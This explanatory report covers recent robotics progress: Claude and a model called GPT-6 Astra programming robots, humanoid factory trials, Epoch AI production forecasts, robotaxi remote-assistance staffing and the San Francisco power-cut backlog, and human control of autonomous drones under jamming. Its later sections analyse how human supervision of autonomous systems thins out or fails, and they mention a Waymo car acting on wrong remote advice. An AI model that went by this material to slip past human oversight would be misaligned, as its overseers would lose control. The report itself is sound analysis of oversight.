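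In August 2025, Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1, the model they used, couldn't do the work alone because it got stuck connecting to the robot. Anthropic has since repeated the test with a newer model.

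Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 did most of the work without a team. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, describe how a researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, gave Claude an initial prompt and then only approved its commands and its moves to the next task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the times were

- 361 minutes for the team without Claude;
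- 181 minutes for the team with Claude;
- 9 minutes 35 seconds for Opus 4.7, averaged over three trials.

Anthropic had made no special effort to improve Claude's robotics skills, so this improvement came from general progress. But the improvement was in programming a robot, and the people Claude was compared with were beginners. Claude connected to the sensors, wrote a control program and detected the ball, but still couldn't fetch it. It moved the robot behind the ball and then knocked the ball about with too little control. After some practice, people with a hand controller could nudge the ball back because they kept watching where it went and correcting their next push.

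The most detailed test of a 2026 model is *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), an October technical report from a research team outside OpenAI. In simulation, the team let GPT-6 Astra study recorded demonstrations before most of the tests and gave it up to ten times the usual number of steps. Astra succeeded more than 95% of the time on several widely used sets of tasks and 81.9% of the time on a harder set called RoboDojo.

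The simulation paused while Astra was thinking, which helped it a great deal. RoboDojo's standard limits allow between 8 and 76 seconds of robot movement, but Astra needed an average of 55 minutes of computation. In a real kitchen, which doesn't pause, Astra would be far too slow to keep food from burning.

The team therefore also tested Astra on eight real robots, with no demonstrations and usually a one-hour limit. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person judged each result.

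| Task on a real robot | Successes |
|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 |
| Folding cloth (one robot arm) | 2 of 4 |
| Finding things in a room (one wheeled robot) | 9 of 23 |
| Inserting a plug (three robots) | 0 of 11 |
| Picking up and dropping an object (humanoid) | 2 of 3 |
| Turning, walking up to something and stopping (humanoid) | 3 of 3 |

The success rates are uncertain because there were few attempts. A system that succeeds 80% of the time on average would succeed in at least 17 of 18 attempts about one time in ten, and one that could insert a plug a quarter of the time would still fail 11 times in a row in about 4% of cases. But the difference between rigid objects and plugs is much too large to be due to chance, and it fits Brooks's view that precise contact is the hard part.

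Some of the successes also depended on human preparation. Astra failed all three attempts to grasp a toy with one pair of five-fingered hands. After someone wrote it a set of ready-made grasping movements, it succeeded in all three new attempts. At other times, it found solutions that demonstrations rarely contain. When the camera on one arm couldn't see the mouth of a vase, Astra moved the other arm until its camera could, then put the flower in.

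The researchers built a simulated flat in which time kept passing, to see how Astra would manage without pauses. Astra opened the refrigerator to put away milk, then went to carry some fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. It correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg, but acted about 90 seconds too late and charred it. It also kept pushing an unfamiliar tap handle that needed to be turned, while the sink overflowed. These individual examples don't give a failure rate, but they show that a robot can carry out an instruction competently and still cause damage because it loses track of what is happening elsewhere.

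### Robots at work

Humanoid robots have begun to do real factory work, but on a small scale. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, says that car makers' trials use single-digit or low double-digit numbers of humanoids at each site, and that many of the humanoids sold go to research.

The Mercedes-Benz trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5 is the best-documented recent case. Apptronik's Apollo 2 robots worked on active production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. They took loose metal brackets out of bins and arranged them in trays in the order each car needed. Google calls this a pilot and reports a 96% success rate. Jeff Cardenas, who runs Apptronik, said the models improved a lot in a few weeks of extra training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but if he is right, the result is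 more impressive than a similar score in a laboratory, where developers can control the lighting and tidy the bins.

How useful a 96% success rate is depends on what counts as a success and who deals with the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot handles one part every 30 seconds and that each failure takes a person two minutes to put right. In an hour the robot would handle 120 parts and fail on about five of them, which would take the person nearly ten minutes. One attendant could therefore look after about six robots. At a 99.9% success rate the same attendant could look after

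60 ÷ (120 × 0.001 × 2) = 250 robots.

The improvement looks small as a percentage, but it would determine whether the robots saved much labour. It would also leave far fewer people close enough to notice if a robot did something it shouldn't.

Published success rates also don't show how much people helped. Infobae reports that the Apollo robots corrected gaps in the trays by themselves. In Anthropic's test, a person approved every command, and in the Astra trials someone was always ready to stop the robot. Physical Intelligence's coach told the robot what to do next. The last three setups all needed a person, though none was teleoperation. Human interventions per hour would measure autonomy better than a success rate alone.

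Evidence on endurance is even thinner. Brooks's factory arm, which had no legs, lasted more than 35,000 hours. The Astra trials weren't designed to measure wear, but they show some of what can go wrong in more complicated machines. A finger joint stalled during repeated grasps, and the hand reached 62°C, the limit Astra had set for itself. Overheating in another robot's torso ended both of its attempts to collect flowers. In two of three plug trials on one arm, a collision fault stopped the robot and Astra couldn't restart it.

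Battery life limits a robot less if it works in one place, because it can plug in or swap batteries. As an illustration, a humanoid that walked for two hours and charged for one would be available two thirds of the time, so a factory would need three to keep two working. A lighter load would drain the battery more slowly.

### Brain or body

Teleoperation can also show how much of a robot's failure rate is due to its body and how much to the AI. Let h be a skilled person's success rate with bare hands, t their success rate when controlling the robot through its own cameras and m the AI model's success rate with the same robot. Then

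h − m = (h − t) + (t − m).

The first bracket is the loss due to the robot's body, sensors and controls, and the second is the loss due to the AI. If a person succeeded 98% of the time by hand and 90% through the robot, and the AI succeeded 50% of the time, the first loss would be 8 percentage points and the second 40.

Hardly any published test measures all three, but Anthropic's comes close for one task. People could steer the robot dog well enough to bring the ball home, and a researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched it automatically. The robot was therefore capable of the task, and the problem was Claude's program. For the T-shirt, the model did as well as the operators on their first attempts, so the AI gap had nearly closed, although the operators might have improved with practice. Nobody reported whether a person operating the robot could have inserted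 the plugs that Astra could not, so that failure could be due to the planning, the cameras or the lack of touch.

The evidence on speed points more clearly to the AI as the main cause of delay. On the humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run thinking, and a single attempt to move an object took more than an hour. Even if the thinking took no time, the attempt would still take more than six minutes, which is very slow for such a simple job. Faster thinking would help most, but the robot's movement would also have to improve.

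A smaller action model can start moving a robot much sooner but is less reliable. On RoboDojo, the smaller model π0.5 succeeded 6.9% of the time alone, and Astra succeeded 15.6% of the time alone. When Astra only set goals for π0.5, the success rate was slightly lower than π0.5's alone. When Astra reviewed π0.5's proposed movements before the robot made them, the rate rose to 25.8%. Adding demonstrations to study raised it to 54.2% but took about seven times as much text processing. The capable planner is still too slow to use alone, the faster controller makes too many mistakes, and combining them takes a lot of computation.

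For most of the tasks in these tests, the AI probably limits the robots more than their bodies do. This supports Cotra's suspicion about software, but it doesn't refute Brooks, because robots are still poor at precise contact and may need better hands for it. People could also get less warning of software improvements. Better hands require new hardware, whereas an over-the-air update could make every robot already in a company's factories more capable overnight. People who had judged those robots safe because they were clumsy would then have to reassess them.

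Hardware could limit robots more than AI does as soon as they have to work all day. Developers test models in attempts that last minutes or an hour, but a factory needs to know how many hours a humanoid runs between breakdowns, how long repairs take and whether another robot can do them. A much better model might keep a humanoid working through a month of night shifts, or it might only wear out the finger joints sooner.

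## How fast the number of robots can grow

Even humanoids that worked all month without a breakdown would change little if factories made only a few thousand a year. An AI company can copy its software almost at once, but factories must build each robot from metal, motors and wiring. In an April 2026 report for Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière estimated how quickly production could rise if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They looked at current growth, how fast industries expanded in past emergencies, and the supply of factories and parts.

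### Production in 2025

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time (2022–2025 trend) |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |

Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Robotic arms are a mature product, and newer figures still show slow growth in their numbers. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. It forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. At that pace, annual installations would double in about ten years.

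If the humanoid trend continued, the world would have about 75 million humanoids by 2031. Epoch AI doesn't trust this projection, because going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Most buyers also want humanoids for research or marketing, because the machines can't yet do much useful work, so current sales are a poor guide to what factories and warehouses would order. The trend is still some evidence of future growth, since makers have barely begun to automate their production lines and could keep increasing output quickly by doing so.

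The quadruped trend is more reliable because customers already use these robots for inspection, security and surveillance. Chinese makers have undercut Boston Dynamics' prices by more than 90%, and the cheapest models cost about $1,600.

### Why the counts differ

Counts of humanoids for 2025 range from 7,000 to more than 20,000. The lowest comes from the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, a September 2026 press release. It covers only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres for professional uses other than research and entertainment. It also includes only sales reported by a sample of suppliers, with no estimate for the rest. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports that many of the robots went to research institutions or to companies collecting data for AI models, so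 it is unclear how strictly the federation applied its definition.

The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped in 2025, as Ngo reported in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026). Another firm, IDC, counted about 18,000, including robots for research and entertainment, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. The highest count, from Interact Analysis, is for production rather than shipments. This difference explains only a little of the range, since Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and recorded 5,215 as sold, according to Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. Which robots each firm includes probably matters much more.

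The counts for the first half of 2026 are even further apart. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports the lowest, from Smart Analytics Global, and The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* reports Counterpoint Research's. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives IDC's total, and Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı*, a Turkish report, breaks it down by company. Two Chinese industry groups give higher figures for Chinese makers alone. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites the Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance, and Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, cite the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100.

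| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January–June 2026 | Agibot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | about 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 |
| Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 (Chinese makers) | – | – |
| Committee of 100 | over 40,000 (Chinese makers) | – | – |

The research firms disagree even about the two largest makers, whose output should be the easiest to check. They may also differ in how many small makers they track. The ten companies that Yeniçağ lists account for about 17,300 robots, so more than 7,000 of IDC's total came from other companies.

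The 40,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Agibot and Unitree together shipped about 17,000 humanoids on the highest of the three counts, which would leave about 23,000 for other Chinese makers, but IDC puts the next-largest maker at about 1,000. The committee may have used a broader definition. Liao notes that it didn't disclose how it counted, so its figure isn't comparable with an earlier report's 14,400 for all of 2025. The high growth rate implied by those two figures might only reflect a change of method.

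It is safer to calculate growth from a single firm's series. Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 humanoids in the first half of 2025 and 19,100 a year later, so the doubling time was

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln(19,100 ÷ 5,100) ≈ 6.3 months.

This is close to Epoch AI's doubling time of six months. IDC's 432% increase implies a doubling time of five months. But if IDC's two totals are comparable, about 13,000 of its 18,000 robots for 2025 shipped in the second half of that year, and the rise from then to early 2026 corresponds to a doubling time of about 6.6 months. Growth may therefore have slowed slightly.

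The forecasters don't expect this pace to last. Smart Analytics Global predicts about 60,000 humanoids for all of 2026 and half a million in 2030, which implies a doubling time of about 16 months. If output kept doubling every 6.3 months, it would reach nearly 12 million in 2030. IDC forecasts 750,000 for that year, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million.

More shipments also don't necessarily mean that robots do more work. *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited*, from Inside Logistics, reports Interact Analysis' finding that only about 10% of the humanoids made in 2025 were in real-world use. Smart Analytics Global, by contrast, classes more than 70% of shipments in early 2026 as industrial or commercial. Those categories may be broad, and a robot that a factory bought for a trial isn't necessarily saving any labour.

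Prices are falling, however. IDC's average price fell from $37,000 to $29,600, close to the $30,000 that Binder assumed when he calculated how quickly a robot would pay for itself. But he assumed a robot that could do a person's job, and most of the robots in IDC's average can't.

### China's share

Chinese companies made more than 95% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, according to IDC, or more than 97%, according to Smart Analytics Global. The 77.9% in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) is the share that customers in China bought, according to Yeniçağ's account of the same IDC data. Chinese makers therefore sold at least 17% of the humanoids shipped in that period to buyers abroad. In 2025, foreign buyers mostly wanted them for academic research and entertainment, according to Interact Analysis' *humanoid robot production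 surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited*.

Production of ordinary industrial robots is less concentrated. China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, but foreign suppliers sold it about 45% of them.

Because China makes nearly all humanoids, its government could do more than any other to speed up or slow down their spread. It already adds to demand through "robot schools", centres where robots collect training data. A country that wanted humanoids without Chinese suppliers, perhaps because of an import ban like the American one covered in a later section, would have to start from a very small industry. IDC credits Figure, the only non-Chinese company in its top ten, with a few dozen robots. Agibot and Unitree together ship more than half of all humanoids, so a security flaw like those researchers found in Unitree's robots could affect a large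 share of the machines in use.

### What past emergencies suggest

If humanoids could do most manual jobs, demand for them would far exceed today's. Epoch AI looked for earlier cases in which demand for complicated goods rose suddenly, and compared how much production multiplied each year before and after the rise. The last column below divides the yearly multiple after the rise by the one before it.

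| Product | Yearly multiple before | Yearly multiple after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

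From the cases it considers most comparable, Epoch AI estimates that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of quadruped robots doubles every ten months, which is a growth factor of about 2.3 a year. A similar shock would raise that factor to between 2.3 × 1.4 ≈ 3.2 and 2.3 × 2.2 ≈ 5.1, and would shorten the doubling time to between five and eight months, in Epoch AI's rounded figures.

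For humanoids, Epoch AI imagines that the shock comes at the end of 2027. It assumes that growth has slowed by then to a doubling every nine months, or a yearly multiple of about 2.5, and that makers produce about 200,000 a year. Three years later, yearly production would be between

200,000 × (2.5 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million and 200,000 × (2.5 × 2.2)³ ≈ 33 million,

which Epoch AI gives as roughly 10 to 30 million.

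Robot production could grow more slowly or more quickly than these precedents suggest. It could be slower because peacetime governments usually can't order factories to switch products, as wartime governments could when they needed car factories to make tanks. It could be faster because a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour might attract more money than any of these products did. Even with urgency and money, building an industry can take years. The rubber industry took four years to build up from almost nothing, despite wartime pressure and huge government funding.

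### Building the factories

A robot maker can't raise output much above its current trend until it has new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant produced trial cars eight months after construction began. Epoch AI thinks six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for a robot factory in China if funding isn't a constraint, though ten to twelve months is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, much of it spent installing equipment, getting it to work reliably and training staff. Western companies could save time by converting car plants. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a large factory in Louisville to electric vehicles.

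To estimate how much space robot makers would need, Epoch AI uses RoboFab, Agility Robotics' factory in the United States. It has 70,000 square feet of floor space and produces 150 to 500 humanoids a year, but the company's target is 10,000. Epoch AI assumes that the factory will reach 60% of this, which works out at about 0.09 humanoids per square foot, similar to the density of a car factory. Ten million humanoids a year would then need

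10,000,000 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet,

or about 20 very large Tesla factories. Construction would take around 40,000 workers, and another 40,000 to 120,000 would run the plants.

The staffing figure is probably the weakest part of this estimate. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and building ten million robots would take nearly 800,000 workers at the same ratio of staff to floor space. Epoch AI expects larger factories to need fewer people per robot, as car plants do. Even 800,000 workers would be a small number for a worldwide industry, so a shortage of workers is unlikely to stop its growth.

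### The shortage of gears

Most parts of a humanoid are plentiful. Manufacturers already make seven billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Reducers are much scarcer. A reducer is a gearbox that sits between a motor and a joint and turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slower, stronger movement. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

Epoch AI compares the number of each kind that the world makes with the number in a fairly simple humanoid. Factories make about three million planetary reducers a year, which suit joints that carry weight, such as those in the thighs. They also make about two million cycloidal reducers, common in elbows. A humanoid with six of the first kind and four of the second gives the same limit for both:

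3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year.

This is about 30 times the output of 2025, or five doublings. At the current growth rate, humanoid makers would reach the limit in about two and a half years. In practice they would run short sooner, because the limit counts every suitable reducer in the world, including those needed for other machines.

Better hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most makers chose similar hands, each robot might need at least three times as many reducers. Three times as many would lower the limit to about 170,000. If Brooks is right that robots need better hands, their number is therefore less likely to grow quickly, at least for a few years. Warehouses and light manufacturing may not need such hands, though, and better software sometimes lets a robot do precise work with a simple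 gripper.

Reducers are also much easier to make than computer chips, because they need precision of micrometres rather than nanometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily and often work near the companies that assemble the robots, so they can improve designs faster than the established Japanese makers. Epoch AI considers it reasonable to expect output to reach at least twice its current level by 2028 and four times by 2030, and thinks a surge in demand could raise it 10 to 30 times.

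If the supply of reducers grew, other parts would become scarce. Current supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors would be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and supplies of servo motors for about 4.5 million. These estimates are probably too low, because little production data is public, but they mean that suppliers of several parts would have to expand together.

### How many by the end of 2030

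Epoch AI combines these limits into estimates of the yearly rate of production at the end of 2030, three years after the imagined surge in demand.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Ambitious but plausible | At or near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

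The humanoid figures are lower than the wartime comparison suggests because makers would spend much of 2028 building factories. Drone production can grow faster. Ukraine's drone makers began in small workshops rather than purpose-built factories, and world production of drones of this type passed two million a year. An attacker trying to hijack robots may therefore have many more drones than humanoids to choose from.

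Epoch AI assumes the surge at the end of 2027 and doesn't predict that robots will be good enough by then. It also assumes that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion, without superintelligent AI directing them.

### Compared with what an AI economy would need

Cotra's imagined AI population includes millions of robots, while Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first fully capable humanoid to 100 million.

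Epoch AI's figures are for yearly production, so they have to be added up before they can be compared with these totals. If output grew at a constant rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 3 million a year at the end of 2030, makers would build about 3 million humanoids in those three years. If it grew to 10 million a year, they would build between 7 and 8 million. The actual totals would be lower, since little of the growth would come in the first year. They could still reach the millions that Cotra has in mind, although the robots might not be the right kinds.

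Lee's 100 million would take longer. If production then doubled every year, makers would pass that total between three and five years after 2030, or six to eight years after the surge. That is faster than Lee expects. But the calculation ignores wear, which is one of his main concerns. If P is yearly production and L the number of years a robot lasts, steady production can maintain only

N = P × L

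robots. Ten million a year would maintain 50 million robots if each lasted five years, but only 10 million if each lasted one. A robot that wore out quickly could therefore keep the total far below 100 million even in a very large industry.

These numbers suggest that once robots are useful and durable, manufacturing alone needn't take decades, which counts against the longest of Lee's estimates. This narrows the disagreement between Cotra and Lee but doesn't settle it, because the numbers don't show when robots will reach that point.

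### When robots build robots

Robotic arms already help make other robots, and capable humanoids could do more of the work. Epoch AI mostly leaves this effect out of its timelines because it would matter only after makers had deployed many capable robots. It expects the effect to shorten those timelines after the first few waves of production.

Using robots to assemble other robots might speed up growth only a little. Epoch AI estimates that 40,000 to 120,000 people could produce ten million humanoids a year. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, each robot would take only about 8 to 24 hours of their labour. Robots could speed up growth more by building factories and making scarce parts such as reducers.

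Epoch AI's estimates imply that humanoid robot production already doubles every 6 to 12 months with people in charge. That is at least as fast as the one-year doubling that Davidson and Hadshar expect at the start of an industrial explosion, in which robots do all the work. Production is probably growing this fast because a small industry can draw on a much larger economy. It can hire workers from elsewhere, convert car plants, and buy cameras and batteries that other factories already make in huge quantities.

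A robot industry that made hundreds of millions of machines a year would need more steel, electricity and mines than other industries could spare. People would have to build this extra capacity unless robots did it. Growth would probably slow as the industry became large unless robots could work on construction sites and in mines as well as on assembly lines, in which case it might continue.

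## Human supervision of self-driving vehicles and autonomous weapons

If the number of robots grows as fast as Epoch AI thinks possible, either more people will have to supervise them or each person will have to supervise more robots. Robotaxi companies have already chosen the second option, and the war in Ukraine is pushing armies to do the same with armed drones.

### What a remote assistant can do

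Waymo has the largest robotaxi fleet in the United States, which grew from about 3,000 cars in February 2026 to roughly 4,000 in October. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. That was Waymo's busiest month in the state, although its cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger.

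In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely assist self-driving vehicles. Interiano (2026) answered for Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Aurora's assistants can't steer, brake or accelerate. They offer information or advice, and the lorry acts on it only if it can find a safe way to do so.

Waymo's reply describes a similar arrangement. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and an assistant from a shared pool answers, on average within seconds. The questions range from whether the cabin is clean to how to get around an obstacle. The car keeps driving while it waits, usually resolves the situation before the answer arrives, and can reject the advice. Nobody watches a car continuously. Waymo also has a tool that lets a specialist prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2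 miles an hour to get out of a lane on a fast road, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

Tesla gives people more control. As a last resort, its operators can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

A remote assistant answering a car's request is too slow to prevent a crash. A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an assistance centre in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds if the centre is in the Philippines. At 25 miles an hour, a car travels nearly 3 metres in 250 milliseconds. If the assistant then takes five seconds to look at the scene and reply, the car travels another 56 metres. Waymo therefore leaves collision avoidance entirely to the car.

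Remote assistants can also give self-driving cars wrong advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* notes that every company claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave it incorrect information, which the car's own check didn't catch. One case doesn't show how common such errors are, and all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their assistants intervene.

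### Forty-three cars per assistant

Waymo told Markey that it has about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time and more than 3,000 cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post from the same day, gives the two figures together. They imply

3,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 43 cars per assistant.

Waymo didn't state this ratio, and it treats operator-to-vehicle ratios as confidential in its letter. The number of cars on the road per assistant is presumably lower, because some cars are parked or charging. But the 70 include specialists who deal with collisions and the police, so fewer people may be free to answer ordinary questions.

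Human Progress, a website that collects evidence of improving living standards, argues that such a small staff shows the cars handle the vast majority of situations alone. The figures support part of this. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo was giving about 400,000 rides a week. That leaves at most

11,760 × 60 ÷ 400,000 ≈ 1.8 minutes per ride,

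which rules out the suspicion that people secretly drive the cars. But if an exchange takes 20 seconds, 1.8 minutes is enough for five of them on every ride. The staffing figures therefore don't show that the cars rarely need help.

Regulators can also set the ratio of remote operators to cars. According to Human Progress, China long required roughly one operator for every three cars, partly for safety and partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, but has since relaxed the rule. Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty under that rule. At its present ratio, it would need about 470 for 20,000 cars. The company expects to need fewer people per car as it grows, because its cars make fewer requests per mile than they used to.

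### The San Francisco power cut

The number of assistants a fleet needs depends on how many cars ask for help at once. If N cars are driving, each makes r requests an hour and each request takes h hours of an assistant's time, the average number of busy assistants is

N × r × h.

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car made two requests an hour and each request took 30 seconds, about 17 assistants would be busy on average. If the requests had unrelated causes, that number would rarely rise much above 30, so a staff of 70 would be more than enough.

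On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, up to 130,000 customers at one point, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many confirmation requests came at once that a backlog formed. Waymo accepts that the delayed answers added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets. It paused the service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

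In the invented example, suppose the power cut makes each car ask for help after every three minutes of driving. Answering promptly would take about 167 assistants. The 70 on duty can answer only 140 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer about once every

1,000 ÷ 140 ≈ 7.1 minutes.

After a tenfold rise in requests, each car spends about 3.6 minutes waiting in the queue and half a minute getting help for every 3 minutes of driving. Cars therefore spend about half their time waiting, whereas three quarters of the staff were idle before the rise.

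Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of the waiting cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to SFCTA, the county's transport authority, at least three Waymo cars hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the electrical fire that caused the outage. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo when they need a car moved.

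Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the assistants treat each car separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't seem to have failed and called the incident an "operational management failure". Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued in *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) that regulators need to control how companies use remote help.

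Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small. Its main remedy was a software update that gives cars information about power cuts so that they can proceed "more decisively". The company therefore dealt with overloaded supervision partly by reducing how often cars request it. This is sensible if the cars usually handle dark junctions correctly, as the 7,000 crossings suggest, but it doesn't help when another unforeseen event leaves many cars needing assistance at once. Zoox, a smaller robotaxi company, told Markey that it monitors how busy its assistants are and takes cars out of service if necessary, which doesn't require predicting the cause of the overload.

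### Safety records and regulators' powers

The power cut doesn't show that the cars drive badly. Waymo reports that over its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. The figure comes from the company, but outsiders can check some of it because Waymo reports its collisions to the federal regulator and publishes its safety data. The mileage is too low for a useful comparison of deaths alone. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, or one for every 80 million miles. At that rate, 127 million miles would produce only one or two deaths. Crash statistics also leave out other harms, such as a stationary car blocking an ambulance.

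Regulators can act against a whole fleet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Companies usually fix faults in driving software with an over-the-air update, so a recall needn't take cars off the road. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can go further and suspend a company's permit. It did this in October 2023 to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise's driverless taxis never returned to service.

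These powers don't require anyone to watch individual cars, so they are useful for a fleet of any size. But regulators normally use them after something has gone wrong, and they work too slowly to help during an afternoon-long power cut. A suspension will also become more disruptive as more people depend on the service. Remote assistance has no federal standard, according to Markey's office. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Markey has asked federal safety officials to investigate it.

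### Approving a strike, vetoing it, or neither

A robotaxi that gets no answer from its human supervisor can decide for itself or stop. What an autonomous weapon does when its supervisors say nothing depends on the role its designers gave them.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| Approval ("in the loop") | Confirms each target before the weapon attacks | No strike |
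| Veto ("on the loop") | Watches and can stop an attack | The strike goes ahead |
| Neither ("out of the loop") | Activates the weapon beforehand | The strike goes ahead |

Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones don't meet this definition because a person flies them and chooses the targets. A weapon can meet the definition without AI, for example by reacting to a simple sensor.

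Suppose one officer supervises ten drones and each proposes a target every five minutes. The officer has 30 seconds for each decision. With 100 drones, this falls to three seconds, which isn't enough to check whether the people targeted are soldiers. If every strike needs approval, most drones will have to wait, and the army loses some of the advantage of having so many. If the officer has only a veto, the drones will carry out most strikes without review. An officer under pressure might also start approving everything, which would protect civilians no better than an unused veto.

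### Jamming and the drones in Ukraine

The remote pilot of an attack drone needs a radio link that carries video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Jammers drown out this link with noise and can also block satellite navigation. They are most effective at the end of the flight, when the drone is far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers.

Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so some drones in Ukraine carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the last stretch alone. The pilot has approved the strike, but can't call it off after losing the link, even if a civilian walks into view. Other drones trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect. This keeps the pilot in control until impact, but the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

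If the software found its own targets, the drone could do without a link for the whole mission, which would solve more of the military problem. There is much less evidence that drones are being used this way. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have already appeared in some conflicts, but adds that they have not been widely deployed. Outsiders often can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target, because film of the strike looks much the same either way. Anews likewise notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a given attack.

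Robotaxi companies decide how much to involve people, but in Ukraine that depends partly on enemy jamming. Because jamming can break the link between a drone and its operator, an army that requires a live link for every strike will lose more drones than one that doesn't.

### American policy and the dispute with Anthropic

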